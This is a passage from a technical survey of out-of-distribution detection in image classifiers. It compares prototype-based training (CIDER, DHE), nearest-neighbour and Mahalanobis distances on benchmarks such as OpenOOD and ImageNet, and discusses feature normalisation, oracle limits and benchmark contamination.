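If wide gaps are useful, a direct approach is to place the prototypes as far apart as possible and then train the network to match them. Zou, Wan and colleagues do this with a method called DHE in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (April 2025). They start with the average feature of each class and adjust these prototypes until every pair has a cosine of 1/(1 − K), where K is the number of classes. The angle between any two prototypes is then 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for a hundred. The prototypes stay fixed while the network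 trains with a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss.

DHE therefore doesn't depend on a dispersion gradient passing through a moving average. In tests by Zou and colleagues on CIFAR-100, it had an FPR95 of 43.52%, compared with 48.89% for CIDER and 62.21% for KNN+. Its AUROC was only 0.43 points above CIDER's. Training took about 50 seconds per pass through the data instead of 131. They attribute the faster training to not updating the prototypes.

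Any prototypes that sum to zero maximise the total squared distance between them, including the two coinciding pairs described above. In the theory behind DHE, Zou and colleagues wrongly state that the maximum requires all pairs to have the same cosine. Minimising their loss does push the cosines towards equality, so the method doesn't depend on this mistake. But at most 129 prototypes with 128 entries each can have that spacing, which is enough for CIFAR-100 but not for ImageNet's thousand classes.

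According to a second theorem, the rate of wrongly accepted OOD images is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. That ratio does not include the positions of OOD images, so the result must depend on an assumption about them.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) question whether one prototype per class is enough. In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, they let the number change during training. Their method splits a prototype in two when its images are unusually spread out and removes any prototype that lies too close to another class. Like CIDER, it updates the prototypes by a moving average.

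### Results on a common benchmark

CIDER's gains come mainly from OOD images that look very different from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), by Zhang, Yang and colleagues including Li and Sun, tested about 40 methods on common benchmarks that separate near-OOD images, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD images, which plainly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs of objects. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

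The figures below are AUROC in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 classes.

| ID data | OOD group | Softmax confidence | Energy | KNN | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.64 | 90.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 91.21 | 92.96 | 94.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 80.91 | 80.18 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 79.77 | 82.40 | 80.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 82.50 | 81.57 | 80.58 |
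| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 90.86 | 93.16 | 90.66 |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 71.10 | 68.97 |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 90.18 | 92.18 |

(The KNN figure for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100 comes from *OODD*, which uses the same benchmark.)

CIDER's lead does not hold in this table. It clearly beats KNN only on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it trails by seven points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. KNN uses a network trained with cross-entropy, so the table doesn't compare CIDER with KNN+. Still, ordinary training with a nearest-neighbour score often did better than CIDER's specialised training. KNN beats both output scores on far-OOD images in all four benchmarks, but on near-OOD images it beats them only for CIFAR-10.

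Several differences from the 2022 experiments could explain CIDER's weaker results. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller network for CIFAR-100, and their test sets don't include LSUN, which accounted for much of CIDER's gain. The dispersion loss may also be a poor fit for near-OOD images, because it pushes all classes apart however similar they are, and information about those similarities could help to place an unfamiliar but similar object. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) offers some support for this. Its method builds a hierarchy of classes into the features, beats CIDER on far-OOD images and does better on difficult near-OOD images when it uses the hierarchy.

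CIDER compares better with KNN on CIFAR-10 when measured by FPR95. *RankOOD* (2025) lists CIDER at 32.11% for near-OOD and 20.72% for far-OOD images, while *OODD* lists KNN at 34.01% and 24.27%. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses under the same protocols. One of the three uses prototypes, though it is not CIDER. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC across near-OOD and far-OOD images.

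The largest recent gains on this benchmark come from methods that use information neither KNN nor CIDER has. *OODD* stores the features of test images that already look unfamiliar and lowers the score of later images that resemble them. On CIFAR-100, this raises far-OOD AUROC from KNN's 82.40% to 93.64%, but near-OOD AUROC only from 80.18% to 82.10%. *TINS* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and reaches an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 of 33.44% for near-OOD images and 2.90% for far-OOD images. KNN's rates are 61.22% and 53.65%, though with a much smaller network trained only on CIFAR-100.

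## How do these methods compare with Mahalanobis distance, and what limits both?

Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Sun and colleagues checked this with the Henze–Zirkler test, which measures how far a set of vectors departs from such a distribution, and the features of every class failed at the 5% significance level. This doesn't show that the assumption harms detection, because with thousands of images in a class, the test can reject features that are close enough to Gaussian for detection. The argument for nearest neighbours therefore depends on the detection results.

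### The 2022 comparison

Sun and colleagues tested both distances on the same networks, and KNN had the lower average FPR95 in every comparison. The table below gives the rates as percentages. For SupCon features, the Mahalanobis column shows SSD+ and the KNN column shows KNN+. The last row gives the average of four published rates for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

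| ID data | Network | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | SupCon | 16.52 | 11.07 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 87.43 | 54.68 |
| ImageNet | SupCon | 63.24 | 38.47 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 63.18 | 38.02 |

The first row averages results that vary widely between datasets. Mahalanobis accepted fewer OOD images than KNN on three of the five: house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%), iSUN (6.02% against 24.68%) and Textures (23.21% against 26.74%). Its average was worse because of LSUN, where it accepted 67.73% against KNN's 18.50%, and Places365 (83.50% against 47.84%). KNN's rates on this network varied less across datasets.

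KNN does better more consistently in the SupCon results. KNN+ beat SSD+ on four of the five CIFAR-10 test sets, and also when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 (38.83% against 45.50%).

The gaps are widest on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute SSD+'s poor result there to the larger number of classes and the complexity of the data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. Another possible cause is how the covariance was estimated. They describe SSD+ as fitting a separate Gaussian to each class, but an ImageNet class has too few images to give an invertible covariance matrix of its own. Software can get around this by pooling the classes, adding a small constant to every variance, or ignoring the directions in which a class doesn't vary. It is unclear from the description which of these SSD+ used, and the choice could change the score considerably.

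### Both distances on CIDER's features

When Ming and colleagues retrained the SupCon networks for CIFAR-10, KNN+'s average lead over SSD+ shrank from 5.45 points to 0.90 (13.66% against 14.56%). SSD+ did better on three of the five datasets and had a slightly higher AUROC (97.38% against 97.22%). KNN+'s remaining lead is smaller than the variation they found between runs of CIDER on the same data.

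On CIFAR-100 they scored both SupCon and CIDER features with both distances, which separates the effect of training from the effect of the distance. The figures are FPR95 in per cent:

| Features | Distance | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | Mahalanobis | 31.19 | 77.74 | 79.39 | 80.85 | 66.63 | 67.16 |
| SupCon | KNN | 39.23 | 80.74 | 48.99 | 74.99 | 57.15 | 60.22 |
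| CIDER | Mahalanobis | 16.68 | 80.34 | 11.07 | 73.82 | 40.06 | 44.39 |
| CIDER | KNN | 23.09 | 79.63 | 16.16 | 71.68 | 43.87 | 46.89 |

The training method mattered more than the choice of distance. Replacing SupCon with CIDER lowered the average by 22.77 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 13.33 with KNN. Replacing Mahalanobis distance with KNN lowered the average by 6.94 points on SupCon features but raised it by 2.50 on CIDER features.

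That last result does not support Ming and colleagues' claim that one of CIDER's advantages over SSD+ is avoiding the Gaussian assumption. The 2.50-point difference is not much larger than the standard deviation of 2.01 between CIDER runs, so Mahalanobis distance may not really be better here, but there is no reason in the table to avoid it. It may work because CIDER trains with a vMF model, which encourages round clusters of similar width that suit a Gaussian with a shared covariance.

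### How feature length distorts Mahalanobis distance

KNN had another advantage in 2022 because it always used normalised features, whereas Mahalanobis detectors for ordinary classifiers usually used raw ones. Müller and Hein propose Mahalanobis++, which changes the Mahalanobis method only by normalising every feature before estimating the class means and shared covariance, and normalising the features of each test image.

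Müller and Hein start from the fact that nearly all the points in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud lie at about the same distance from the origin. If a feature has 1,024 entries, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its length will be about 32, give or take 0.7. They compared the feature lengths in SwinV2-B, an ImageNet transformer with 1,024-entry features, with the lengths that the fitted Gaussians predict. The real lengths varied far more, both within classes and from one class to another.

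A shared covariance works badly when classes differ in the length and spread of their features. Suppose the features of class A are about 10 long and spread sideways with a standard deviation of 1, while those of class B are about 30 long and spread sideways with a standard deviation of 3. With equal numbers of images, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An ordinary image of B that is two of B's standard deviations from the class mean is 6 away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 36/5 = 7.2. An unfamiliar image five of A's standard deviations from A's mean is 5 away, so its squared distance is only 25/5 = 5, and it counts as more familiar than the ordinary image of B. After normalisation, both classes spread by about 0.1, and the squared distances become roughly 4 for the ordinary image and 20 for the unfamiliar one.

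SwinV2-B shows the same pattern. Images with long features got large Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, and many OOD images had short features and passed as familiar. Artificially lengthening the OOD features made them easier to detect, and shortening them made them harder to detect. This also explains some failures on plain black or single-colour pictures, which barely activate the network and so produce short features. In a test of three networks on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the raw Mahalanobis detector accepted at least 10% of the images for 5 to 14 kinds, depending on the network. Mahalanobis++ accepted fewer than 10% of the images of every kind on all three networks.

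Normalised features can't be exactly Gaussian because they lie on a sphere, but they fit the detector's assumptions better. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, and found that normalisation reduced this difference from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B. Wrongly rejected ID images were also spread more evenly, coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

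### The test on 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein then compared detectors on 44 publicly available ImageNet models, using five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent and the result for the one SupCon network in the set. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, and GEN is an output score.

| Detector | Average of 44 models | SupCon ResNet-50 |
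|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 44.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9 | 63.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 95.5 |
| GEN | 43.6 | 53.5 |
| NNGuide | 44.8 | 41.9 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 47.3 |

Mahalanobis++ beat KNN on all 44 models. Even raw Mahalanobis distance beat KNN on average, which reverses the 2022 ranking. GEN, an output score, was also 5.3 points ahead of KNN, so measuring distance between features does not by itself guarantee an advantage over output scores.

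KNN came closest on the SupCon network, the kind Sun and colleagues had recommended for it. Raw Mahalanobis distance failed completely on that network, and normalisation lowered its FPR95 by 51 points. The energy score was within 0.3 points of KNN, and adding ReAct's cap on extreme feature values lowered its FPR95 to 42.1%, better than either distance method. This supports the earlier evidence that SupCon features also help output scores.

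The SupCon result also makes SSD+'s 63.24% on ImageNet weaker evidence against Mahalanobis distance. According to Müller and Hein, SSD+ already normalises its features, so raw feature length can't explain why it did so badly. Mahalanobis++ uses a covariance pooled over all classes and reached 44.5%, although its test sets differed from the 2022 ones and KNN did worse on them. SSD+'s treatment of the covariance is therefore a plausible cause of its poor result.

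Normalisation made Mahalanobis worse on three of the 44 models, by between 2.5 and 2.9 points. Two are vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, whose feature lengths are already roughly those expected under a Gaussian. The third is a ResNet-50 without SupCon training, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ averaged 44.13% over eight networks and KNN averaged 50.86%, where lower is better. KNN did better on only one network, a ResNet-34, with 74.44% against 74.51%. Every detector did poorly on that network. Small networks trained only on CIFAR-100 seem to learn features that give any distance-based method little information for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

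### Which features suit Mahalanobis?

If normalisation helps some networks and hurts others, an intermediate setting may be better than either extreme. That is the idea behind the method of Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They replace a feature z with

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β to 0 leaves the feature alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary normalisation. At β = 0.5, features of length 4 and 16 become 2 and 4, so the difference in length shrinks without disappearing.

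To choose β without OOD images, Janiak and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for properties of the ID features that correlate with good detection. They settled on the product of two quantities. The first is local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the features vary in around a typical image, based on distances to its 50 nearest neighbours. The second is the rate at which variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Models with a lower product tended to detect OOD images better with Mahalanobis distance. Classification accuracy predicted detection much less well, and networks more than ten points apart in accuracy often detected OOD images about equally well.

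Across 12 ImageNet transformers, the average FPR95 was 40.1% for KNN, 37.2% for raw Mahalanobis, 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 35.3% for the version with a chosen β. Mahalanobis++ again beat KNN on every model. Choosing β helped most where full normalisation made detection worse. On two vision transformers, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen β brought it back to 35.8% and 25.3%.

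The rule for choosing β improves on Mahalanobis++ by 0.7 points on average, but its justification is less convincing. A lower product is better when comparing models, yet the rule sets β at a turning point in the product within one model, and that point is usually a maximum. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern between models need not hold within one, so the rule is best regarded as a useful empirical recipe.

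They also found that the most useful directions for detection vary between networks. Some networks needed only a few of the highest-variance directions, while others needed nearly all of them. One transformer did best when the detector used mainly the directions in which ID features hardly vary. A fixed weighting of the directions is therefore unlikely to suit every network.

### What a classifier never learns

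Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to both distances in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: training a network to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what sets a dog apart from either. (The first author is Yucen Lily Li of New York University, not Sharon Li.) If the dog's feature lands among those of the trucks, no distance can recover the information that the network has discarded.

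In their clearest example, they trained a small network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used the dogs as OOD images. Telling a cat from an airplane or a truck doesn't require the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and the two animals overlapped heavily in feature space. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on new examples of each. A real detector never sees OOD features in advance, so they treat any error the oracle makes as irreducible for every method based on those features. They tested four ImageNet networks, and on difficult OOD datasets the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups.

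The linear oracle gives only an approximate upper limit on performance, because its boundary must be flat. If OOD features lie between two ID clusters, like the fox between cats and dogs, a distance-based method can reject them where a flat boundary can't. In hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can often separate the groups along another direction, so the estimate may still be close, but an error by the linear oracle doesn't prove that the error is irreducible.

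The oracle also did much better than Mahalanobis distance, so the features often contained useful information that the distance did not use. Li and colleagues gave Mahalanobis some of the oracle's advantage by finding the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number worked best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the avoidable gap to the oracle.

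That gain isn't available in practice, because the useful directions depend on the OOD images. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues tested this only with Mahalanobis distance, but irrelevant directions should also affect KNN, because it weights every direction of the normalised feature equally.

Another of their experiments weakens the case that a better Gaussian fit improves detection. They gradually replaced the estimated covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into plain distance from the nearest class mean. As they did this, the Gaussian model fit the ID features steadily worse, but detection steadily improved. Normalisation may therefore help Mahalanobis++ mainly by stopping feature length from dominating the score, with the better Gaussian fit as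 a by-product.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did much worse. The same objection applies to output scores, since the network computes its logits from the same features.

None of these tests used CIDER, so they don't measure how much its training would help. The reasoning still applies to CIDER, because its losses don't reward the network for learning features that distinguish an unfamiliar dog from a cat.

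### How far can the test scores be trusted?

A poor score can also come from a faulty test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced one such case to a test on scanned documents that used memos as the OOD class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's stored ID data included them. A detector based on how features respond to small disturbances inside the network had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, because it correctly scored the memos as familiar. Mahalanobis distance had 55.5% and KNN 63.4%. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the three scores rose to 91.1%, 93.7% and 92.4%.

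Balachandran proposes a check for this kind of leak. A classifier trained with labels separates a leaked class from the rest almost perfectly, because the network learned that class, while detectors without labels do badly. In controlled tests, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Across 24 combinations of network and standard image dataset, it flagged only a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Balachandran attributes that flag to the difficulty of the pairing rather than a leak, since CIFAR-100's detailed categories already cover much of what CIFAR-10 contains. The same pairing is part of the near-OOD test on which CIDER trailed KNN by seven points, so a leak is unlikely to explain that result.

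The audit did not extend to ImageNet, where a different fault is common. As Balachandran recounts, Bitterwolf and colleagues showed in 2023 that some widely used OOD test sets contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, in some cases in more than half of the images. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Bitterwolf's group released a hand-cleaned set, NINCO, and Müller and Hein report results on it separately. Normalisation lowered Mahalanobis's average FPR95 by 10.9 points on NINCO, compared with 7.6 over all five datasets, so contaminated test images probably don't explain Mahalanobis++'s improvement.
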